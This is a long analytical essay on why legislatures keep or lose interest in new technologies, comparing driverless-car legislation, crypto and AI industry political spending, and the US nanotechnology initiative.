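The UK Parliament is the clearest example of a legislature that acted without being prompted by use or accidents. In 2018 the government asked the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which review the law and recommend reforms, to work out what legal changes self-driving vehicles would require. They consulted three times and reported in January 2022. In November 2023 the government introduced a bill based largely on their recommendations. The Automated Vehicles Act became law on 20 May 2024, when Britain had no commercial driverless taxi service.

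The act requires a self-driving vehicle to be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver. A company must take legal responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives, and the person in the driving seat is immune from prosecution for most driving offences while the system is in control. The act also creates independent incident investigators. Most of this depends on detailed regulations, which ministers planned to complete in the second half of 2027.

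American events may have had some influence, since the Law Commissions studied the Tempe crash, but Britain had no equivalent of the Exxon Valdez. An official body worked on the reform under a long assignment, the government had a majority in the Commons, and no bloc of senators could hold the reform up by withholding consent, as can happen in the United States.

### The federal bills return

House members reintroduced the SELF DRIVE Act in 2020 and 2021, and a subcommittee held a hearing on new drafts in July 2023, but neither chamber voted on a national framework in any of those years. The table compares the growth of driverless services with the progress of federal bills.

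| Congress | Driverless services | Federal bills for national rules |
|---|---|---|
| 2017–18 | Test fleets; a small paid Waymo service near Phoenix from December 2018, mostly with safety drivers | House passes SELF DRIVE Act; Senate committee approves AV START; no Senate vote |
| 2019–20 | Waymo opens rides without a safety driver to the public near Phoenix | SELF DRIVE Act reintroduced; no floor vote |
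| 2021–22 | Cruise starts charging for driverless rides in San Francisco | SELF DRIVE Act reintroduced; no floor vote |
| 2023–24 | Waymo grows from about 10,000 to 150,000 paid rides a week; Cruise shuts down its service | Hearing on drafts; no floor vote |
| 2025–26 | Waymo passes 400,000 paid rides a week | SELF DRIVE Act clears subcommittee, 12–11; truck rules clear committee, 62–2; neither is law |

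Up to 2024 the two columns move in opposite directions. They rise together only in the current Congress, and growth in use is one of several explanations for that. Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) reports that an industry group representing Waymo and others pushed for the new SELF DRIVE Act and that unions resisted it. The bill would preempt state laws on autonomous vehicles and allow cars without steering wheels. According to Legis1's *House Markup Hearing Advances 12 Auto Safety Bills* (2026), the Trump administration had also made deregulating the cars a priority. In the statement *Markup of 12 Bills* (2026), Dingell, the Michigan Democrat who had co-sponsored the bill, gives competition with China as a reason not to delay.

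The House subcommittee vote on 10 February 2026 was far closer than the unanimous committee vote of 2017, with every Democrat opposed to the bill. Smart Cities Dive (2026), a trade publication, reports that Debbie Dingell withdrew her sponsorship and voted no, although she still expected an agreement between the parties to become law. The main dispute was over preemption. A month earlier, Brooks (2026) acknowledged to the subcommittee in *Center for Auto Safety testimony for Energy and Commerce* that some of the vehicle bills before it would improve safety, but called others "anti-consumer gifts to industry" that would wipe out state and local protections. States had far more to lose than in 2017 because several now had working rules.

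Accidents played a part in this debate but, again, did not decide it. In January a Waymo car had struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the Fox News report *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states* (Briceno, 2026), the bill's sponsor, Bob Latta of Ohio, presented national standards as the way to answer questions about safety. As in 2018, each side could use the incidents to support the case it was already making.

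The other route was the highway bill. Congress reauthorises federal road and transit programmes about every five years, and the existing programmes were due to expire on 30 September 2026, so the new bill was an obvious piece of must-pass legislation to which other measures could be attached. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved its contribution, a set of car safety measures called the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, by 48 votes to 1 on 21 May, according to its *E&C Advances 16 Bills to Full House* (2026). The package contained no major provisions on driverless cars.

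The Transportation and Infrastructure Committee did better with trucks. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) describes the first federal framework for driverless trucks and buses to advance in Congress. It is part of the five-year, $580 billion BUILD America 250 Act, which passed by 62 to 2 in committee, not in the full House as the title suggests. The bill would give the Department of Transportation two years to write a safety standard for these vehicles. Manufacturers would have to show, in a documented "safety case", that a vehicle drives at least as safely as a human. Vehicles carrying hazardous materials or mainly children would need a human operator on board, and remote drivers would have to be in the United States. The bill would also direct the department to formalise NHTSA's crash-reporting order, so legislators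 were building on an agency's response to accidents.

Far fewer driverless trucks than robotaxis were on the road, so if use drove attention, the car bill should have done better than the truck bill. Part of the reason it did not seems to be that federal law already preempted state rules on commercial truck safety, and the truck bill only extended this to driverless trucks. For cars, preemption would take authority away from the states. The truck bill also gave labour a place on the committee that would recommend further rules. Outside Congress, though, Chenoweth (2026), in *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules*, reports public wariness and litigation as the trucks moved from testing into service.

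The highway bill then ran late. Four Senate committees had to write parts of it, and Roll Call's *'Time's a-ticking' on highway bill, senators acknowledge* (2026) reports that Shelley Moore Capito, a member of the Commerce Committee, did not think that panel had started. In July the House postponed its floor vote until September at the earliest (Ogozalek, *Graves*, 2026). Congress instead extended the existing programmes to 11 December. No Congress has renewed them on time (Wilson, *What You Missed in the Transportation Reauthorization This Summer*, 2026).

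Congress was about to miss the new deadline too. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), a spending text dated 8 December, includes a "Further Surface Transportation Extension Act" and stopgap government funding until 19 March 2027. The driverless-truck framework had therefore not become law, and neither had the SELF DRIVE Act. Both bills will expire when this Congress ends on 3 January unless members attach them to another bill first.

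### Why the same kind of accident leads to different results

By the summer of 2026, the events view had begun to fit what some members of Congress did. Waymo cars had blocked emergency crews, driven through construction zones and made traffic jams worse. DiFeliciantonio (2026), in *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington*, traces the scrutiny to jams on 4 July and to failures during a power cut. Later that month Kevin Mullin, a Democrat whose district is just south of the city, introduced the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act, a bill on how the cars should behave around fires and crashes (ABC7 San Francisco, *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis*, 2026). But it was only one bill, and Mullin belonged to the minority party.

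The administration was responding to the same kind of problem. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) describes work on new federal requirements for how driverless cars behave on the road. An agency can write such rules under its existing powers, but it can also drop them after a change of president.

An accident's effect on a bill seems to depend heavily on the bill's purpose. When the Exxon Valdez ran aground in 1989, the stalled legislation would have imposed duties on the oil industry, and the spill made it embarrassing to keep blocking it. When Uber's car killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018, the pending bill would have let companies put more such cars on the road with fewer state controls, and the death made it embarrassing to pass it. Both events strengthened the people who wanted to restrain the industry, but they needed a new law in 1989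 and only needed the Senate not to act in 2018. If the Senate bill had simply required permits, a similar death might have helped it.

The other condition is whether someone already had the authority to act. California could suspend Cruise in three weeks because the company needed the state's permission to operate. Arizona had required so little of driverless car companies that its governor had to improvise a response. When FTX collapsed, Congress was in a position more like Arizona's, with angry customers and no settled federal regulator for much of the crypto business.

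A defender of the events view could say that the accidents were too small to be a real test of Congress. One death, or a pedestrian dragged twenty feet, is a much smaller event than an oil spill across a thousand miles of coast. Perhaps a robotaxi fault that killed dozens of people in one day would produce a federal law within months. The record doesn't rule that out, but it suggests that members would use whatever bill text was ready, which for cars would be the SELF DRIVE Act.

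By the three-year test, attention to driverless cars has lasted in the states but lapsed and revived in Congress. Even states without the cars are still taking up the subject. Pope (2026), in *Virginia doesn't have driverless cars yet*, reports that the state's General Assembly will consider legislation in 2027 to allow them. At the federal level, the companies have kept asking for roughly the same things since 2017, exemptions from old standards and relief from state rules. Their persistence explains the return of the SELF DRIVE Act in years without a notable crash better than accidents do.

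## The view that attention follows organised money: crypto

Crypto companies have pressed Congress as persistently as driverless-car companies and with far more money, most of which they spent after the worst scandal in their industry's history. If a technology keeps legislators' attention when a well-funded group wants something from them, crypto should have kept it.

### Why small groups organise

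The American economist Mancur Olson set out the underlying theory in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He pointed out that a favourable law benefits everyone in a group, including those who did nothing to get it, so each member does best by leaving the effort and expense to others. This challenged what political scientists had often assumed, that people with a shared interest would band together to pursue it.

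Whether anyone pays for a campaign depends on how the gain is divided. Suppose a law is worth V to a whole group, a campaign for it costs C, and one member would receive a fraction F of the gain. That member will fund the campaign alone if F × V exceeds C. If a rule is worth $1 billion to an industry and one exchange does a fifth of the business, the exchange gains $200 million, and it would pay for a $50 million campaign even if its competitors gave nothing. If the same rule costs a hundred million customers $10 each, they also lose $1 billion in total, but most won't find out about it, and nobody will spend more than $10 to stop it.

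James Q. Wilson, a political scientist, applied similar reasoning to legislation in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980). If a measure benefits a few and spreads its cost over many, the result is "client politics", in which the industry usually gets its way quietly. If benefits and costs both fall on small groups, organised interests fight each other. A measure that helps many people at the expense of a few usually needs a political entrepreneur, such as a senator or campaigner who turns the issue into a scandal. When benefits and costs are both widely spread, Wilson expected ordinary majority politics.

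A crypto crash drives away journalists and casual investors, but the companies that survive already employ lobbyists and have as large a stake in the law as before, or a larger one if regulators respond by suing them. On Olson's reasoning, legislators should therefore keep hearing about crypto long after the public has lost interest.

The theory explains who organises better than it explains what they get. Richard Hall and Frank Wayman studied three bills in House committees for *Buying Time* (1990) and found that contributions made sympathetic members work harder on a bill, although earlier research had found little effect on votes. In 2016 Joshua Kalla and David Broockman published an experiment in which a campaign group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to attend when the group described the visitors as donors. On this evidence,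 money buys legislators' time more reliably than their votes, which is a good reason to consider attention separately from favourable rules.

### A lost tax fight and the fall of FTX

In the summer of 2021, senators planned to pay for part of a large infrastructure bill by collecting unpaid tax on crypto gains. The bill required crypto "brokers" to report customers' trades, which Congress's tax staff expected to raise about $28 billion over ten years. Companies feared that the definition would cover people who validate transactions or write wallet software and have no customers to report on. Trade groups and users made a large number of calls to the Senate, and a bipartisan group of senators negotiated narrower wording. By then any change needed unanimous consent. Richard Shelby of Alabama objected after another senator blocked his military spending proposal, and the broad definition became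 law that November.

The industry kept lobbying. In December 2024 the Treasury published a rule that applied the reporting duty to some decentralised finance (DeFi) services, which let people trade through software without handing their tokens to a company. Congress cancelled the rule within four months, with the Senate voting 70 to 28 in favour of the resolution. Few voters can have known about it, which is roughly what Wilson meant by client politics.

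The exchange FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022 with about $8 billion of its customers' money missing. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the largest donors in that year's elections. He had supported a Senate bill to put much of crypto trading under the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which many companies expected to be gentler than the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Congressional committees held several hearings on the collapse that December, and the bill made no further progress. The collapse had damaged a bill that the industry wanted, as the Tempe crash had damaged the Senate's driverless-car bill.

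The events view explains that winter well, but it explains the following years less well. In May 2024 the House passed FIT21, a bill to settle which agency regulates which tokens, by 279 to 136, with 71 Democrats in favour. Most of the industry supported it. Some members argued that clear rules would have protected FTX's customers, so the collapse did help their case. But if attention had simply followed the losses, one would expect a tougher, earlier bill.

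Regulators gave crypto companies another reason to keep lobbying Congress. The SEC held that most tokens were securities under laws from the 1930s, and in June 2023 it sued Coinbase, the largest American exchange. Only Congress could permanently settle whether those laws applied. Meta and its partners never needed comparable legislation for the metaverse, which is probably why their wealth did so little to keep it on the agenda.

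### The 2024 election and the stablecoin law

The payments company Ripple, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Coinbase were the main funders of Fairshake, a super PAC set up in 2023. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Fairshake and its affiliates spent more than $130 million on the 2024 elections, mostly on advertisements that did not mention crypto. They spent about $10 million opposing Katie Porter, who lost California's Senate primary, and about $40 million opposing Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a critic of crypto who chaired the Senate Banking Committee and lost his seat.

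Brian Armstrong, Coinbase's chief executive, concluded that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career". White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, gives reasons to doubt the record behind that claim. Of 39 candidates whom a Coinbase-linked advocacy group endorsed in 2024, 27 already had at least a 90 per cent chance of winning, and 32 were incumbents. Brown lost by less than four points in a state that Donald Trump carried by about eleven, so he might well have lost anyway. But Fairshake could still influence Congress if members believed it might decide their elections.

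The GENIUS Act followed in July 2025. It covers stablecoins, which are tokens meant to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. Issuers must back every token with cash, short-term Treasury debt or similar assets, publish their reserves monthly, and pay holders no interest. A cloture vote failed in May, but after negotiations the bill passed the Senate in June by 68 to 30, with 18 Democrats in favour. The House passed it by 308 to 122.

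It is hard to say how much of this is due to the money. Trump had courted crypto voters during his campaign, his party controlled both chambers, and the Treasury liked the idea of new buyers for its debt. The Democratic votes are more interesting evidence. Fairshake had spent about $10 million each on Ruben Gallego of Arizona and Elissa Slotkin of Michigan in 2024, and both voted for the act. But they may already have agreed with it, since Fairshake chose candidates it considered friendly.

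### The CLARITY Act

On 17 July 2025, the House passed both the GENIUS Act and the larger bill the industry wanted, the Digital Asset Market Clarity Act, which passed by 294 to 134. *Digital Asset Market Clarity Act of 2025*, a summary by the legislative tracker Amendment, explains how the bill would divide authority between the SEC and the CFTC. A token could start under the SEC and move to the CFTC once its network was certified as a "mature blockchain system", which broadly means no one person or company controls it. Exchanges, brokers and dealers would register in new categories and keep customers' assets separate from their own, which FTX had failed to do. Some DeFi activities would be exempt.

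In the Senate the bill met resistance from other organised groups. Banks feared that exchanges would draw deposits away by paying rewards on stablecoins, and saw these rewards as a way round the GENIUS Act's ban on interest. In January 2026 Coinbase withdrew its support the day before a planned committee vote, partly over proposed limits on the rewards, and the chair postponed the vote. The Banking Committee approved the bill by 15 to 9 in May, with at least two Democrats in favour, since the committee had only 13 Republicans.

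The CLARITY Act's sponsors had hoped for a signing by 4 July. *CLARITY Act Stalls* (Mathew, 2026) attributes the delay to disputes over stablecoin yield, DeFi and ethics. The ethics dispute was over whether the law should stop the president and other officials from profiting from crypto while in office, and Trump's family had crypto businesses. Campaign spending by exchanges could not easily settle that dispute.

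On 15 September the motion to end debate received 49 votes to 50, eleven short of the 60 it needed. According to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026), all the Democrats and four Republicans opposed it. Gallego and Slotkin did not vote for it, though Fairshake had spent heavily on them two years earlier.

The next day PYMNTS's *Crypto's DC Blowup Leaves Banks, Issuers and Exchanges Looking to SEC* (2026) described an industry turning to the two agencies for answers Congress had failed to give. Companies can get favourable rules this way without legislative attention. The SEC had already dropped its case against Coinbase in February 2025. But a later administration could reverse an agency's position, so the companies still have a reason to want a statute.

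The bill will expire when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. According to a study by the exchange Bybit and DefiLlama Research, covered in Bulusu's *Democratic Senate can't thwart crypto rules but may slow regulatory process* (2026), passage before then is possible but unlikely, and narrower tax changes are more achievable. EconoTimes' *Chalom Expects CLARITY Act to Remain Stalled Until 2028* (2026) reports that Joseph Chalom, chief executive of the crypto company Sharplink, expects a wait of more than a year. In Basis Desk's *Patrick Witt* (2026), dated 3 December, the former White House adviser Patrick Witt puts the odds of reviving even parts of the bill below 50 per cent. This report is the latest, but it is weaker evidence because an AI system wrote it under a human editor.

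### What the spending explains

Crypto passes the three-year test if publicity peaked in late 2021. Between late 2024 and the end of 2026, Congress cancelled a tax rule, passed the GENIUS Act, held committee votes on the CLARITY Act in both chambers and attempted to open a Senate floor debate on it. The metaverse received no comparable attention from Congress after its peak. The 2025 price boom complicates the comparison, since some of the attention to crypto may have followed renewed excitement rather than the industry's money.

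Congress took up crypto taxes in 2021 and the CFTC bill in 2022, before Fairshake existed, so its spending cannot have created the attention. The industry may have spent heavily because Congress and the SEC were already interested in it. The money can plausibly explain why the subject didn't fade after FTX collapsed, when crypto had few reputable supporters and legislators could have left it to the courts.

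The money did much less to help the larger bill, the CLARITY Act. Both bills had the same donors and the same Congress, but only the GENIUS Act passed. That stablecoin law was narrower, and its sponsors made enough concessions to banks and Democrats to get past 60 votes. The CLARITY Act had to satisfy banks, exchanges, DeFi developers and senators who wanted limits on the president's businesses. Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues followed 98 issues in Washington for *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009) and found that the better-funded side had at most a modest advantage and that most issues ended without any change in policy. The CLARITY Act looks like a fairly typical case.

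The bill was eleven votes short, and support among Democrats fell between 2025 and 2026 while the industry was spending more than ever. Both facts weaken the argument that the industry nearly won and needed only a few more friendly senators.

### Europe legislated without a Fairshake

The European Union passed its main crypto law before the United States did. Facebook's 2019 plan for a global currency, Libra, had alarmed finance ministers and central banks. The European Commission proposed the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) in September 2020, and negotiators agreed the main terms in June 2022, five months before FTX collapsed. The European Parliament approved it in April 2023 by 517 to 38, and it has applied in full since the end of 2024. A crypto company needs authorisation from one member state and can then operate in all of them. Token issuers must publish a document describing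 the risks, and stablecoin issuers must hold reserves.

Crypto companies did lobby in Brussels, and in March 2022, after an industry campaign, the Parliament's economic committee voted 32 to 24 against wording that could have restricted the energy-intensive method behind bitcoin. But the industry had no equivalent of Fairshake there. European political parties can accept at most €18,000 a year from any one donor, and many member states ban or limit company donations. Commission officials, who do not stand for election, drafted the law.

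EU attention to crypto has continued since. MiCA requires the Commission to report on how the law is working, and in December 2025 the Commission proposed moving supervision of crypto firms from national authorities to the EU's markets regulator. This comparison is consistent with the view that organised money can keep a subject on the agenda, but not with the stronger view that a subject needs such money to stay there. The EU also gave companies much of the legal certainty that American firms spent hundreds of millions of dollars trying to get, although with duties that some companies disliked.

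### The AI industry copies the method

Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto's Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (February 2026) described AI investors following the example crypto set in 2024. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) summarises the method as raising a huge fund, using it to punish candidates who favour rules the donors oppose, and giving money to allies in both parties.

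Leading the Future, the largest AI network, started in August 2025. It wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that would preempt state AI laws. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose firm also funds Fairshake, gave it $25 million each. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna are also among the main donors. By April 2026 the network said it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026).

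Public First, the rival network, wants stronger safeguards. It had received $20 million from Anthropic by March, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). Sledge adds that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million, and that the company has given millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that none of the money is spent on elections.

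Public First doesn't fit Olson's theory well. Almost everyone would benefit from preventing an AI catastrophe, and groups that large and scattered rarely organise. But his formula allows for a member who values the result enough to pay for the whole campaign, and a rich donor worried about extinction could be that member. Anthropic also has products to sell, and David Sacks, as White House AI adviser, accused it in 2025 of seeking rules that would hurt smaller competitors. Either way, the safety side's political spending depends on a few donors who could stop giving.

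The two networks put $50.7 million into the primaries, by Sledge's count. Much of it went to New York's 12th District, where Leading the Future spent more than $8 million opposing Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, and Public First supported him. Sledge puts the total there at $21.3 million, and Fortune (2026) at $27 million. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also supported regulation and had campaigned on AI safety. On election night, Lasher told the companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you."

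Both networks could still claim good records. CNBC reported that 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won their primaries, and that Bores was the only loser among Public First's candidates in 11 races. Many of those candidates were already favourites. As public anger about data centres and jobs grew, the networks retreated, and by late October they had put only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general-election races, according to Sledge.

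Stan puts AI super PACs' spending at $79 million across 68 seats. Among competitive general-election races, they spent the most backing Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, who lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Public First's side did better in Colorado. White notes that it opposed the Republican incumbent, Gabe Evans, who lost to the Democrat Manny Rutinel. In October Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

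The crypto committees spent over twice as much as the AI ones and did little better. *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that they had about $260 million available. They spent $64 million in Ohio to stop Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate, but Brown won. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake won all 74 races where its candidate was already the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million backed candidates who lost.

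These defeats are weaker evidence that political money is ineffective than they look. Democrats did well nearly everywhere, and Fairshake had put about $75 million behind Republicans and $30 million behind Democrats. Brown's two results also matched the national trend. He lost in 2024, a good Republican year, when the industry spent $40 million against him, and won in 2026, a good Democratic one, when it spent more. The same caution applies to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026), which found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost had records favourable to AI. Republicans in general were friendlier to data centres, so their party may explain the losses just as well as their views on AI do.

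Which seats were won and lost may matter more for legislative attention than the totals. Bryan Steil of Wisconsin, who chaired the House subcommittee on digital assets and so could call hearings on crypto, lost his seat despite nearly $2 million in support from crypto groups. In Nebraska, Pete Ricketts, a Republican ally on the Senate Banking Committee, kept his after Fairshake spent $13.5 million against his opponent. White argues that the industry's power in Congress rested on members' fear of its money and that they now have less to fear. But members also take up subjects to restrain an industry, and Brown returns to the Senate with more reason than most to take an interest in crypto.

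## The view that attention lasts through agencies and budgets: nanotechnology

Federal agencies reported spending over $2.2 billion on nanotechnology in 2024, although the press largely lost interest in it more than fifteen years ago. It has never had a sponsor that spent on the scale crypto companies did to keep Congress interested in them. According to the institutions view, support has lasted because of the agencies, grant programmes and reporting duties that the government set up while nanotechnology was popular.

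### Quiet periods and bursts

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, two American political scientists, developed the theory behind this view in the early 1990s. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006), in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, start from the premise that a government, like a person, can attend to only a few things at a time. It therefore leaves most subjects to "subsystems", small communities of committee members, agency officials, lobbyists and experts who each know one field well. These communities can make progress on thousands of subjects at once, while Congress as a whole and the president take up the most prominent ones a few at a time.

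Policy changes slowly inside a subsystem. Baumgartner and Jones call a subsystem dominated by a single interest a policy monopoly. It depends on outsiders staying indifferent and on a simple, attractive image of the policy. Its members can usually answer complaints with small adjustments. Nuclear power had such a monopoly while people associated it with economic progress and technical expertise. The monopoly began to collapse when opponents replaced that image with one of danger. At such moments newcomers demand a say, their involvement attracts others, and a modest push can produce a large change. Several committees, agencies and states can usually claim some authority over a subject, so campaigners who fail in one place can try another.

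Their example of a burst is crime. In the late 1960s press coverage, public concern and congressional hearings on crime all rose together. Congress passed a major crime act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. The three measures then stopped moving together and the subject went back to the specialists, but the new spending programmes had already been created. Institutions set up in a burst "remain in place after public and political involvements recede", often for a long time. Downs had noticed this too, and Baumgartner and Jones also explain who looks after a subject once the public has forgotten it.

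The theory describes this pattern better than it predicts it, since nobody can tell in advance when a subject's image will change. It also leaves open how closely the specialists supervise a subject in the quiet years.

### Passing a law leads to more lawmaking

Ryan (2018) argues in *Constructing Congressional Activity* that Congress tends to return to a subject after passing a law on it, rather than moving on. Party leaders are unsure how a new subject will affect their party at the next election, and they know more about subjects on which they have already legislated, so they can be expected to keep returning to those.

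He tested this on bills sorted by policy area, with data going back to 1973, using error-correction models. These suit two series that wander over time but tend not to drift far apart. In a standard form, the change in legislative activity A depends on another series X, such as laws passed:

ΔA(t) = a + b × ΔX(t) − g × [A(t−1) − k × X(t−1)]

The term with b is the immediate response to a change in X. The bracket measures how far activity was from its usual relation to X in the previous period, and g is the share of that gap that closes by the next period. If g were 0.4, 40 per cent of an unusual burst of activity would disappear by the next period. Ryan found that activity in each chamber has a long-run equilibrium, and that passing legislation, even an important bill, promotes later policymaking in the same area.

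Nearly 39 per cent of the bills came from two areas, government operations and public lands, where bills pass unusually easily, but the results hardly changed when Ryan excluded both. A bigger limit is the breadth of the policy areas. Nanotechnology is a tiny part of science and technology, so Congress could return to that area every year without mentioning it. The method also cannot fully separate a law's effect from whatever made the subject important enough to legislate on. Ryan's mechanism concerns what party leaders know, whereas the institutions view relies on agencies and expiring programmes. Either could explain why Congress came back to nanotechnology after its first law.

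### Grey goo and the 2003 act

President Clinton launched the National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000 to coordinate research across federal agencies. It was the first formal national programme of its kind, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2015).

The most dramatic fear about the technology predated the programme. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer Eric Drexler imagined molecule-sized machines that could build things atom by atom, including copies of themselves. If they escaped and kept multiplying, they might consume the living world and leave only a mass of replicators, which he called "gray goo". Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, warned a much wider audience of this danger in *Wired* magazine in April 2000. A briefing for a U.S. House of Representatives committee hearing summarised Joy's article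 and added that many experts considered it science fiction, although it had started a debate.

Scientists disputed whether the machines were possible. Richard Smalley, who had won a Nobel prize for helping discover the carbon molecules called buckyballs, argued that the machines could not work as Drexler described. Drexler co-wrote a 2004 paper arguing that molecular manufacturing would not need free-roaming replicators, so nobody would have a good reason to build them.

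*Nanotechnology Legislation on Fast Track* (2003), a report from the American Institute of Physics, describes a House hearing that March at which members of both parties, the White House and witnesses from IBM and JP Morgan all supported a research bill. Senator George Allen, a Virginia Republican and a champion of the bill, told the committee that no more than 5 per cent of senators or their staff knew what nanotechnology was. Congress passed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act that autumn, and President Bush signed it in December 2003. It authorised about $3.7 billion over four years.

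The statute, published on GovInfo, treats grey goo as a research question. It directs the National Research Council to carry out a one-time study of responsible development, covering self-replicating nanoscale machines and their release into nature, as well as the use of nanotechnology in developing artificial intelligence. The council reported in 2006 that nobody could yet reliably predict what the kind of manufacturing Drexler proposed might achieve, and no legislation followed. A one-time study takes a legislature little effort, which was probably the right amount for this alarming but speculative danger, since nobody has built such a machine.

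### A safety bill with almost no opponents

By then researchers were more worried about ordinary toxicity. In March 2004 Eva Oberdörster of Southern Methodist University reported brain damage in fish exposed to buckyballs. Semiconductor Digest's *Nanotoxicity* (2004) found little concern about the study in Congress. Ron Wyden, the Oregon Democrat who had sponsored the research act in the Senate, wanted more research first and said it was too early for "a battery of new regulations". Allen was setting up a congressional caucus to promote the field, and a House member was drafting a bill to put $750 million into helping companies bring nanotechnology to market.

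The main attempt to strengthen the safety side came four years later, when the research act's spending authority was about to expire and the House Science Committee had a reason to reopen it. The committee's chairman, Bart Gordon of Tennessee, complained that the agencies still had no well-designed or properly funded programme of safety research. According to House Science Committee Democrats' *National Nanotechnology Initiative Amendments Act* (2008), his bill would have made the initiative set objectives, with deadlines for the near-term ones and ways of measuring progress. The bill dealt with how the government planned and paid for research, and would have placed no new limits on companies that made nanomaterials.

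The House passed the bill by 407 to 6 on 5 June 2008, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *House Passes Legislation to Strengthen Nanotechnology Safety Research* (2008), released the same day. The margin suggests consensus more than intense interest. The Congressional Record shows that Gordon moved to suspend the rules, a procedure the House uses for uncontroversial bills. It limits debate to forty minutes, bars floor amendments, and requires a two-thirds majority.

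The Senate version was introduced on 16 July, and ProPublica's *S.3274* records no major action on it after that day. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nanotech Safety High on Congress' Priority List* says the Senate was expected to take up the legislation in committee but ran out of time. The bill died when that Congress ended. AIP's *House Passes Nano Bill* (2009) reports that the House passed an identical text by voice vote on 11 February 2009, but it didn't become law either.

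The bill failed because nobody in the Senate wanted it enough to spend scarce time on it, not because an organised group had blocked it. One would expect this of a subject that had lost its publicity and had not yet caused a disaster. In its statement when the bill returned, Pew took it as proof of growing congressional interest. Given what followed, it seems more likely that a few committee members and their staff cared about the subject and the rest were happy to vote yes.

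### Money without a new law

Congress normally sets up a programme and suggests how much to spend on it in an authorising law, then provides the money through annual appropriations. The Congressional Research Service's *Nanotechnology* (2016) notes that Congress has authorised no funding explicitly for the initiative beyond fiscal year 2008 but has continued to appropriate money to the agencies. Attempts at a full renewal failed in three of the four Congresses that sat between 2007 and 2014. One bill pending in September 2016 would have changed only the initiative's reporting requirements, and Congress passed it a few months later. Among other changes, it reduced the frequency of the initiative's outside review from every three years, as the 2003 act had required, to every four.

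Legislators' interest had clearly faded, and for a time funding fell too. Appropriations rose every year to a peak of $1.913 billion in 2010, then fell by 25 per cent by 2016, while total federal research funding fell by less than 1 per cent. The institutions view does not easily explain that drop, because a programme protected by its institutions should not lose far more than other research programmes. Spending then recovered to $2.248 billion in 2024, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026). That is a record in cash terms, although inflation since 2010 more than accounts for the increase. The White House asked for $1.449 billion for 2026, about a third less than the 2025 estimate, though Congress does not have to follow the request. Most of the reduction would fall on the National Institutes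 of Health and the National Science Foundation, while defense spending would rise.

These totals are weaker evidence of legislative attention than a single budget line would be, because Congress never votes on a nanotechnology budget. Each agency decides how much of its research counts as nanotechnology, and the White House adds up the figures. The total can include a cancer grant that uses nanoparticles, even if no member of Congress thought of it as nanotechnology spending. Agencies can also change what they include, as NASA recently did when it added work from its science directorate.

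The 2003 act does require the initiative to publish a budget report every year and undergo an outside review every four. The latest review, summarised in the National Academies' *Securing U.S. Nanotechnology Leadership Through Renewed and Expanded Infrastructure* (2025), recommends that Congress renew the initiative and reorient it towards shared research facilities. It puts the investment from 2002 to 2022 at about $40 billion. The required reviews were therefore still producing requests for congressional action nearly two decades after the authorisation lapsed.

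The routine may have helped the American programme last, since programmes without one did not always survive. The Congressional Research Service counted more than 60 countries that set up similar initiatives after the American one. It reported in 2016 that several, including Britain, Japan and Russia, seemed to have moved away from central nanotechnology programmes, some towards themes such as health care. But the American programme also funds universities, national laboratories and defence contractors, the sort of small, concentrated group that Olson expected to organise, so the organised-interest view may explain part of the case. Officials have helped by tying the programme to newer priorities, and the 2026 supplement justifies nanotechnology largely by what it contributes to AI, quantum computing and semiconductors.

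### Technical rules in the United States and Europe

Regulators acted mostly without new legislation. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began in 2008 with a voluntary scheme that asked companies to describe the nanomaterials they were making. About thirty took part, and the agency estimated that about 90 per cent of the nanomaterials probably on the market went unreported.

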